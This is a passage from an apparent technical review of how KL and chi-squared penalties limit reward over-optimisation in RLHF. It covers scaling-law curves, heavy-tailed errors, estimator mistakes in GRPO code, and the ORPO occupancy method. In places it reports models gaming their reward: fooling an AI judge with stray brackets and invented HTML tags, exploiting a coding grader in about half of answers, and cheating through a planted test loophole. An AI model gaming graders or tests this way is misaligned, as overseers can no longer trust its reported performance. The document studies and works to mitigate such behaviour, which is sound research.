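Any coefficient below about 2.2 gives a lower true reward than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition. Larger coefficients raise the true reward by at most 0.015, while always picking B would raise it by 0.555. The gain is so small because the reweighting uses only the proxy score, which ranks C above B.

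The formula limits how common a rare action can become. If the proxy's highest and lowest scores differ by $W$, the optimal policy makes no action more than $e^{W/\lambda}$ times as likely as it was originally. In the example, $W=3$, so the limit is a factor of 2.1 at $\lambda=4$ and 20 at $\lambda=1$. With a pass-or-fail reward of 1 or 0 and $\lambda=0.05$, the limit is about 485 million.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* adds that the optimal policy gives every action some probability if the reference policy does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few outputs. The mathematics is right, but the penalty gives only slight protection against collapse, since at $\lambda=0.25$ the policy in the example picks A only about three times in ten thousand.

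### Gao and colleagues' curves

For their gold-model experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used models from the GPT-3 family: a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, a gold reward model of 6 billion, and proxies from 3 million to 3 billion. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ and the gold score set to zero at the start, two formulas described how it changed:

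$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: }\; d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ the later damage. The first curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and the second at $d=e^{a/b-1}$.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt (a KL of about 6), and it then predicted results well for up to 60,000 answers (a KL of about 10). The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. They chose it because the alternatives fitted worse, and it probably fails at the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

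In the best-of-$n$ experiments, both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted all sizes and only $b$ fell as the proxy grew. The gold score peaks at $e^{a/b-1}$, so even a modest fall in $b$ moves the peak to a much higher KL. The amount of data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL.

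Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given KL, as theory predicts, but its gold score at that KL did not measurably improve. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping training early would. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. PPO already limits how far each update moves from the previous policy, and they could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

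*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy score, so a KL limit that suits one method can be wrong for another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality as KL grows for methods that train no separate reward model.

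### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives conditions under which a small KL divergence offers no protection against over-optimisation. The paper models the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and the conditions depend on how quickly extreme errors become rare. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability, under the reference policy, that a quantity exceeds $t$. The quantity's distribution is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(t)$ shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential, so that $e^{st}\bar F(t)\to\infty$ for every $s>0$.

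If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has a mean proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a very high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$.
2. Raise the total probability of all answers that score above $t$ to $c/t$, and scale down the rest.
3. Each of these answers scores more than $t$, so the mean proxy reward rises by at least about $c$.
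4. The KL divergence is roughly $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$. With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ rises.

Suppose $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$ and $c=10$. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy gives answers that score above the threshold 1% of the time instead of once in a billion. This raises the mean proxy reward by about 15, with a KL of 0.15. With a threshold of a million, the mean again rises by about 15, but the KL is only 0.0003. If the tail is exponential instead, with $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$, the same construction has a KL of about 10 at both thresholds.

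Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy can have only a slightly higher true reward. If heavy-tailed errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without limit even at a tiny KL, while the true reward stays about the same or falls. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. It is reward hacking in Laidlaw's sense only if the true reward falls below the reference policy's, which doesn't always happen. The formula for the optimal policy is also undefined in this case, because $Z$ is infinite for every coefficient.

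The result also applies to language models, because writing a token just adds it to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. It does not imply that training will reach the dangerous policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow too.

The theory is more encouraging when the errors are light-tailed. If they are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit, the true reward of the penalised optimum grows without limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The result can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is right on average for answers of every quality, but its scores are noisy for mediocre answers and exact for all others. Selecting ever higher proxy scores then yields mediocre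 answers that scored high by chance, and the average true reward returns to its starting value. The penalty fails in the three-action problem for a similar reason. The rewards there are bounded, so there is no heavy tail, but the proxy's error depends on the true reward because it occurs only on the worst action.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with Starling. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, but Starling's distribution for random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. If a policy used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13 and its mean proxy reward would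 rise by only about 0.02.

Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely with these two models. However, a sample of 16,000 texts would probably miss a flaw that affects one text in a million, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works. They attribute the over-optimisation in Gao's experiments to errors that depend on the true reward. Gao and colleagues had reached a similar view, because independent, well-behaved noise would only have slowed the rise in gold score, whereas the score fell.

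### Low average error

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model ensures low regret, but that at any fixed level of error there are realistic data distributions for which the trained policy can still have high regret. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

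The three-action problem shows why. The proxy is wrong only about C, by 8 points, so its average error under the reference policy is just 0.08. Yet a policy trained on the proxy without a penalty ends up with a true reward of −5, when it could have had 1.

If the reference policy instead picks C only once in a thousand times and the proxy gives it 15 points, the average error falls to 0.02, a quarter of what it was. But with $\lambda=1$ the penalised optimum now picks C 99.9% of the time, up from 9.8%. This happens because the average weights C's error by its small probability under the reference policy, while the optimum depends exponentially on C's score. A larger coefficient would prevent this, but the same problem would return if C were rarer and its score high enough.

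### Training code may apply a different penalty

These results concern the exact objective, which common training code does not always optimise. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of estimating the KL from sampled tokens. If $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the trained model's, one estimate is $-\log\rho$ and the other is $\rho-1-\log\rho$. Both are correct on average. Programmers can use each estimate in two ways, by subtracting it from the reward or by adding it to the loss, which the software minimises by differentiation. Only one of the four combinations follows the gradient of the stated objective.

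| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log\rho$ | Correct gradient, stable training | Zero gradient on average, often unstable |
| $\rho-1-\log\rho$ | Wrong gradient, training collapses | Gradient of a different penalty, stable training |

Because the gradient is zero, a developer can set a large coefficient and add only noise, without restraining the policy. The bottom-right combination is standard in GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average. It amounts to penalising $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ at each token, with the two policies swapped.

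In the three-action problem with $\lambda=1$, the intended penalty produces a policy that picks C 9.8% of the time. With the swapped penalty, the policy picks C 59% of the time and has a true reward of −2.7. The swapped penalty mainly discourages the policy from abandoning actions the reference policy often took, and does little to discourage it from making a rare action common.

Shah and colleagues did not test this danger, because they trained on mathematics problems with correct answers. In that setting, the correct version did better than GRPO's. With Qwen2.5-7B and a coefficient of 0.05, it scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training material.

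### Recent results with reward models and AI judges

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with no penalty, with a KL penalty, and with their own method, gradient regularisation (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Gradient regularisation penalises the size of the policy gradient to steer training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where the researchers expect the proxy to be less accurate. The first three rows below give win rates against reference answers in chat tasks, and the others give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

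| Reward used in training | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
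| Automatic check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Automatic check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The 1.5B model trained with an AI judge gives the clearest evidence for the KL penalty. Its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5% with the penalty, but without it fell to 1.9%, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition. In runs with an AI judge, the models learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. But repeated runs are reported only for the 0.5B mathematics models and the 1.5B chat models, so the drop to 1.9% may come from a single run. The chat results also come from a search for the best strength of each method.

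Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found similar reward hacking without a KL penalty and with penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge that scored answers without reasoning first, and measured the result with a larger gold judge.

The coefficients may have been too small. The judge gave scores from 0 to 9, and a coefficient of 0.1 gives a weak penalty even after GRPO rescales the scores within each group of answers. If Liu, Yu and colleagues used GRPO's standard code, they also tested the swapped penalty. Their experiment is good evidence that adding a small KL term to a GRPO run doesn't protect against over-optimisation, but weaker evidence against the objective itself.

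A KL penalty strong enough to stop a model from exploiting its grader can also remove most of the benefit of training. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without regularisation exploited the grader in 49.8% of its answers. A strong KL penalty suppressed this behaviour, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

For pass-or-fail rewards, the exact optimum of the penalised objective suggests that a KL penalty should work better than this. At that optimum, two answers with the same proxy score keep the relative frequency they had before training, whatever the penalty coefficient. If a model solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and cheats successfully 0.1% of the time before training, the optimum has 200 honest solutions for every cheat. But on a problem the model cannot solve honestly, only cheating earns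 the reward. A neural network also uses the same parameters for all problems, so cheating learned on one can spread to others.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds that this sharing can either suppress or amplify cheating. In a setting where it suppressed cheating, raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 cancelled the improvement and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference policy's mix of honest and dishonest successes, which was worse than the mix training reached without the penalty.

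### Dropping the penalty when answers can be checked

Many developers of reasoning models stopped using the KL penalty in 2025. These models train on mathematics or programming problems, and a program checks their answers. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) compared runs of a 7-billion-parameter model with and without KL terms, and the run without any had the best average score on three benchmarks. *DAPO* (2025) leaves the term out because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. In *Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write code for graphics processors, a KL coefficient of only 0.001 caused the reward to plateau.

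A survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a similar experiment by the developers of Skywork-OR1. The penalty pulled their model back until its KL was almost zero, and its score on a mathematics competition stopped improving. But the survey also lists two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and whose models improved substantially. Other comparisons found little difference. *iGRPO* (2026) recommends a coefficient of zero because the gains from the penalty were marginal. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) found a negligible effect on final scores, though its developers kept the penalty in their final run.

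These experiments support dropping the penalty for the tasks they cover. They are weak evidence about over-optimisation, because when a program compares an answer with the correct one, the proxy is close to the true reward and there is little to exploit. The LeetCode environment with a planted loophole also has automatic checks, but the model learned to cheat there.

The penalty can also stabilise training, a purpose unrelated to proxy errors. Large training runs often learn from answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote. Shah and colleagues found that training on such answers could become unstable without a KL term, and that two of the four combinations stabilised it.

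Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that the accumulated KL from a fixed reference otherwise dominates the objective and stalls training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference when validation scores drop or the KL suddenly rises. With repeated resets, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but no longer limits its total distance from the original policy. After $i$ rounds of full optimisation, each starting from a reset reference, the exact optimum is the same as for a single round with coefficient $\lambda/i$. In the three-action problem, four rounds at $\lambda=4$ give the policy for $\lambda=1$, with a true reward of 0.167.

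Yet resetting the reference model helped in practice. In a summarisation task scored by a gold model, Ackermann and colleagues raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% with a fixed reference to 78.1% with resets. No single KL coefficient did as well, so the formula for the optimum cannot explain the gain. They attribute the gain to training moving through flatter regions of the proxy reward.

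### Whether a guarantee supports the penalty

The KL objective does not guarantee that true reward will stay at or above the reference policy's. In the three-action problem, proxy and true reward are positively correlated and the policy is exactly optimal for the KL objective, yet every coefficient below 2.2 lowers the true reward. A positive correlation does imply that a large enough coefficient raises the true reward, but finding out how large requires access to the true reward.

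Two weaker bounds do hold. First, if optimisation is exact, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^{W/\lambda}$. Second, for any policy, the mean true reward cannot change by more than $V\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, where $V$ is the range of true rewards. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. In the example with $\lambda=4$, the mean true reward can fall by at most 0.43. But once the KL reaches 2, the second bound is at least as large as $V$ and excludes nothing. Even choosing the best of 20 answers gives a KL of about 2.

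Both bounds limit the damage from a bad proxy but do not improve the proxy itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same distinction when it calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge". The bounds are informative only when the policy stays very close to the reference. The successful runs with reward models and AI judges worked more because of a well-chosen coefficient than because of either bound, and the theory gives no way to choose that coefficient from the proxy alone.

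## Chi-squared penalties on the states and actions visited

Unlike a KL penalty, a chi-squared penalty comes with a formula for its coefficient, which Laidlaw and colleagues derive from their no-fall theorem. Their penalty also compares two policies' occupancy measures, while the RLHF penalty compares only the probabilities of actions in each state.

### The bound and its proof

Suppose the proxy $\tilde R$ has correlation $r>0$ with the true reward $R$ under the reference policy. Then for any policy $\pi$ that visits only states and actions the reference policy also visits,

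$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference policy, in units of the true reward's standard deviation. The true reward enters the right side only through $r$. The proof takes four steps:

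1. Standardise both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Call the results $Z$ and $\tilde Z$.
2. Take the remainder $\tilde Z-rZ$, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for. Under the reference policy its mean is 0 and its variance is $1+r^2-2r^2=1-r^2$.
3. Under the new policy, the mean of the remainder is $\sum(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})(\tilde Z-rZ)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this sum to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.
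4. The same mean equals the standardised proxy gain minus $r$ times the standardised true gain. Rearranging gives the theorem.

The third step uses chi-squared because a correlation controls only the variance of the proxy's error, and the change in the error's mean is at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small change in mean when only the variance is controlled. In the heavy-tailed example from the KL section, the reward has a finite variance, but raising the threshold from a thousand to a million leaves the gain in its mean at about 15 while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. Over the same range, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ rises from about 316 to 10,000.

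Removing the constants from the right side leaves the objective that training should maximise:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The required coefficient rises from zero for a perfectly correlated proxy to nearly the proxy's full standard deviation, $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, for a weakly correlated one. A larger coefficient than the formula gives is also safe, so a designer who knows only that $r$ is positive could use $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. However, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that no policy can gain more than $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{\chi^2}$ in proxy reward over the reference policy. With a coefficient of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, the penalty therefore at least cancels any such gain, and exact optimisation cannot improve on the reference policy's penalised score.

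Laidlaw and colleagues prove that $r\ge1-\epsilon$ if a learned reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most $\epsilon$ times the variance of the true reward. This lower limit on $r$ is useful only when the errors are small. In the three-action problem, the mean squared error is 0.64 and the variance of the true reward is 0.55, so the limit is negative.

### The three-action problem again

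Here $r$ is 0.27 and the proxy's standard deviation is 0.556, so the formula gives a coefficient of 0.535. For a given chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, proxy reward rises most when each reference probability is raised or lowered in proportion to its standardised proxy reward. Multiplying each probability by $1+\tilde Z$ gives 0.028 for A, 0.918 for B and 0.054 for C. The resulting policy has a true reward of 0.645, compared with 0.445 for the reference policy.

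The next table compares the gain that the theorem certifies with the actual gain for several policies, in standard deviations of the true reward:

| Policy | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | √χ² | Certified gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted policy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| KL optimum at λ = 1 | 0.77 | 0.98 | −0.64 | −0.38 |
| Always B | 0.85 | 1.01 | −0.44 | 0.75 |
| Always C | 4.45 | 9.95 | −18.9 | −7.4 |

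The bound is valid in every row, but it certifies only about half of the tilted policy's gain, and it does not certify "always B", the best policy. A policy gets a positive certificate only if its proxy gain is more than $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the largest gain possible at that distance. With $r=0.27$ the threshold is 96%, and "always B" reaches only 85% because it gives up the high proxy reward of C.

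The exact optimum goes slightly further than the tilted policy. It never picks A, picks C 5.9% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.647. Under the KL penalty, no coefficient gave a true reward above about 0.46, because the KL optimum multiplies C's probability by an exponential of its proxy score, while the tilted policy multiplies it by a linear function of that score.

But the good result depends on using the right coefficient:

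| Coefficient ÷ proxy standard deviation | Probability of C at the optimum | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 1.0% | 0.445 |
| 0.96 (the formula) | 5.9% | 0.647 |
| 0.8 | 6.9% | 0.589 |
| 0.6 | 9.2% | 0.448 |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 0.285 |
| 0.4 | 21% | −0.27 |
| 0.2 | 100% | −5 |

Because of the square root, the proxy gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to distance along a straight line away from the reference policy. The optimiser therefore either stays at the reference policy or moves until some probability reaches zero, so the coefficient acts partly like a switch. A coefficient below 0.6 standard deviations results in reward hacking, and below about 0.36 the optimum is always to pick C.

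The bound also discourages new strategies, even good ones. If the reference policy uses a strategy once in a million decisions and the new policy uses it half the time, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 500. With $r=0.27$, the theorem then guarantees an improvement in true reward only if the mean proxy reward rises by more than 480 standard deviations. The method is better suited to improving a competent reference policy than to discovering behaviour that the policy almost never shows.

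### Why action probabilities are not enough

In a task with a single decision, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent. Over a sequence of decisions, small changes in action probabilities can add up. In Laidlaw and colleagues' example from the insulin simulator, a policy gives slightly lower doses than the reference policy because using insulin lowers the proxy reward. It makes 288 such decisions a day, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on action probabilities reflects only the slightly lower doses, while an occupancy penalty reflects the abnormal glucose levels, because the reference policy seldom produces them.

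They also prove that no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee in general that true reward won't fall below the reference policy's. The result covers KL, chi-squared and every other divergence in the same family, and it holds for any increasing function applied to the total. For each penalty, they construct an environment where some policy beats the reference policy on the penalised objective but has a lower true reward.

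In the construction, a good state leads irreversibly to a bad one, and the proxy ranks the bad state above the good one. Two further states, where the proxy and true rewards agree, keep the overall correlation positive. The reference policy leaves the good state with a probability of 1% per step, and the new policy with 2%. With $r=0.5$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the KL divergence between the action probabilities in that state is only 0.004, but the share of time in the bad state rises from 12.5% to 16.7% and the true reward falls by 0.083 standard deviations. Lengthening the horizon and lowering both exit probabilities to match makes the action divergence arbitrarily small, while the loss barely changes.

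The new policy lowers the occupancy objective because its penalty exceeds its proxy gain of 0.083 standard deviations. Even when the penalty counts only states, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 0.166 and the penalty is 0.144.

For language models that answer a single prompt, the distinction mostly disappears, because the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two KL penalties agree even if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. This equivalence does not extend to chi-squared, which multiplies along a sequence where KL adds. It also does not cover agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because their environment can respond unpredictably.

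### The ORPO algorithm

An occupancy measure has no simple formula in a large simulator, so the penalty needs an estimate. The algorithm of Laidlaw and colleagues, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), gets one from a discriminator, a second neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and record the states and actions that each visits.
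2. Train the discriminator $\hat d$ to minimise $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\log(1+e^{-\hat d})]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\log(1+e^{\hat d})]$. At the exact minimum, $\hat d(s,a)$ equals the logarithm of $\mu_\pi(s,a)/\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$.
3. Estimate the chi-squared divergence as the average of $e^{\hat d}-1$ over the current policy's data.
4. Replace the proxy reward with $\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\big(e^{\hat d(s,a)}-1\big)$.
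5. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

The fourth step follows from differentiating the objective. Raising the share of time the policy spends on a state and action changes the penalty in proportion to the occupancy ratio there, so an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm can treat the penalty as part of the reward. For a KL occupancy penalty, the adjusted reward is $\tilde R-\lambda\hat d$.

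At the tilted policy in the three-action problem, exact ratios would change the rewards of A, B and C from 0, 1 and 3 to 0.51, 0.54 and 0.62. This adjustment removes nearly all of C's advantage, and the rest moves the policy further towards the exact optimum.

The estimate is sensitive to noise at the start of training. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, the trained policy begins as a copy of the reference policy, so the true ratios are all 1 and the true divergence is zero. The fourth step therefore divides one small, noisy number by another.

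Laidlaw and colleagues compared the discriminator's output with exact log-ratios in the glucose simulator and found that the two matched well. The match may have been much worse in the traffic environment. When Liu and colleagues re-ran the original code there in 2026, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4. A network that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of $2\log2\approx1.39$, so this discriminator had learned almost nothing about how the policies differed.

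### Six penalties in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues crossed the two divergences with three things to compare: action probabilities, time spent in each state, and time spent on each state and action. The state-only version has the same guarantee if both rewards depend only on the state. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds at the best coefficient, with the standard deviation, in thousands for traffic and glucose:

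| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 6.24 ± 0.09 | 16.94 ± 0.07 |
| States, χ² | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | 9.07 ± 0.06 | – |
| States and actions, χ² | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | 9.17 ± 0.11 | – |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 6.33 ± 0.11 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
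| States, KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | 7.07 ± 0.11 | – |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | 6.86 ± 0.17 | – |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |

The clearest result is that penalties on occupancy worked better than penalties on action probabilities. In the glucose experiment, neither action penalty beat the reference policy at any coefficient, while the chi-squared penalty on states and actions achieved 86% of the gain available from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the action penalties left the true reward roughly unchanged, while all four occupancy penalties raised it, but the best of them achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain.

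The advantage of occupancy penalties is less clear in the traffic environment. The action penalties did nearly as well as the best occupancy penalty, and the chi-squared penalty on states alone barely improved on the reference policy. The action penalties may have done well because blocking the ramp requires a car to stop where human drivers hardly ever stop, so the hack can be detected from the action probabilities too.

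The choice between chi-squared and KL matters less than which distributions are compared. Chi-squared has a small lead in traffic and glucose when both penalties cover states and actions, and KL on states alone gives the best pandemic score. Chi-squared is far ahead only in the gridworld, and its lead there is smaller than the table suggests. The full sweep in the same paper contains better KL scores, 7.62 for states and 7.32 for states and actions, at a coefficient of 0.08. A later search in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* covered divergences, occupancy types and coefficients, and selected KL between state-action occupancies for traffic, glucose and the gridworld. That search was for a component of a different method, but its result gives no sign that chi-squared is essential.

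Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest that chi-squared and occupancy penalties work across a wider range of coefficients. The glucose sweep does not show this advantage for chi-squared, since chi-squared and KL penalties on states and actions each beat the reference policy at three coefficients spanning a factor of five. But in the language-model task, the gold score exceeded the reference policy's at chi-squared coefficients from 0.0008 to 0.08, and at KL coefficients of only 0.025 and 0.08.

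### The language-model comparison

Besides the gold scores, Laidlaw and colleagues measured win rates against the reference policy, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Penalty | Coefficient | Median win rate | Range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 0.0008 | 52.83% | 51.98% to 53.98% |
| KL | 0.025 | 51.50% | 11.93% to 53.75% |

The medians differ by little more than one percentage point, so the case for chi-squared here is mostly that it is more reliable. The evidence for this is one failed run out of ten, which used the KL penalty. If both penalties were equally likely to fail, a single failure would be a KL run half the time.

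The code for this task also differs from the theorem. It penalises $\chi^2$ without the square root, so the formula for the coefficient no longer applies. And it adds both penalties to the PPO loss in a form that changes what they do. With $w$ for the trained model's probability of the sampled answer divided by the reference model's, the two terms are

$$\lambda\left(w+\frac1w-2\right)\ \text{for chi-squared},\qquad \lambda\left(\log w+\frac1w-1\right)\ \text{for KL}.$$

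Both terms have the correct average, but training follows their gradients. The KL term is the one GRPO uses, and its average gradient is that of the swapped KL penalty. The average gradient of the chi-squared term is that of the swapped KL plus half the chi-squared divergence. (Both statements are approximate because PPO reuses each batch of answers for several updates.) The experiment therefore compared a swapped KL penalty with the same penalty plus chi-squared.

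In the three-action problem at $\lambda=1$, adding the chi-squared term cuts the probability of C from 59% to 2.8% and raises the true reward from −2.7 to 0.466. The intended KL penalty gives a lower true reward of 0.167. The language-model results are thus reasonable evidence that a chi-squared term helps, but they do not show how it compares with a correctly implemented KL penalty.

### Coefficients that worked and coefficients the theorem allows

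If the best coefficient for states and actions in the sweep by Laidlaw and colleagues were the one in the formula, it would imply a value of $r$:

| Environment | Best coefficient ÷ proxy standard deviation | Implied r | True reward at best coefficient | True reward at full standard deviation | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.2 | 0.98 | −1.15 | −1.85 | −2.28 |
| Pandemic | 0.02 | 0.9998 | −11.17 | −12.20 | −12.26 |
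| Glucose | 0.2 | 0.98 | −47.6 | −113.3 | −72.6 |
| Tomato gridworld | 0.2 | 0.98 | 9.17 | 7.99 | 5.86 |

Correlations this high would be surprising for proxies that lead to severe reward hacking, though they do not rule it out. The paper's discussion describes the correlations as clear and positive but gives no value to compare with 0.98. For the state-only penalties, the best coefficients imply correlations of 0.87 in the traffic and glucose environments and 0.98 in the other two.

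If the real correlations are lower, the policies that did best had a weaker penalty than the guarantee requires. Their improvement is still consistent with the theorem, which has to cover every possible error that fits a given $r$, because the errors in these simulators may be less harmful than the worst case. In the three-action problem, the errors are as harmful as the worst case, and a coefficient of 0.2 standard deviations gives a true reward of −5.

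The scores at the full standard deviation test the theorem directly, because it applies at that coefficient whatever $r$ is. In glucose, the true reward was −113.3, well below the reference policy's −72.6. Under the theorem, an exact optimum could not do worse than the reference policy. Training started from a copy of the reference policy, which is already optimal at this coefficient, and moved to something much worse. The discriminator may have misestimated the occupancy ratios, or PPO may have failed to optimise the adjusted reward. PPO also received a small bonus for random behaviour, which the theorem does not include. Another possible cause is discounting. The theorem bounds a return with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a horizon of about eight hours of simulated time. A score that gives more weight to later hours could fall even if that return did not.

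The same thing happened with KL. As the coefficient on states and actions rose from 0.03 to 0.3, the true reward in the glucose environment fell from −49.6 to −127.3, so choosing a large coefficient to be safe would have harmed the simulated patient. A likely explanation is that with a large coefficient the adjusted reward consists mostly of the estimated penalty, so PPO learns from the discriminator's errors.

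The gridworld improvement from 5.86 to 7.99, at a coefficient of one standard deviation, is also hard to credit to the theorem. At that coefficient, an exact optimiser would gain nothing by leaving the reference policy, and could only tie with it by tilting the policy exactly in proportion to the proxy. The result is also unstable, since Liu and colleagues got scores below 1 in this gridworld with coefficients between 0.4 and 1 standard deviations.

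*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether any positive coefficient makes the square-root chi-squared objective rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe policy and one that hacks the visible reward. It trains all three policies in each of four gridworlds. In the tomato garden, such a coefficient existed for none of ten seeds with one way of choosing actions and for three of ten with another. It existed for no seeds in a world where the agent collects rocks and diamonds, while results for the other two worlds ranged from none of the seeds to all of them.

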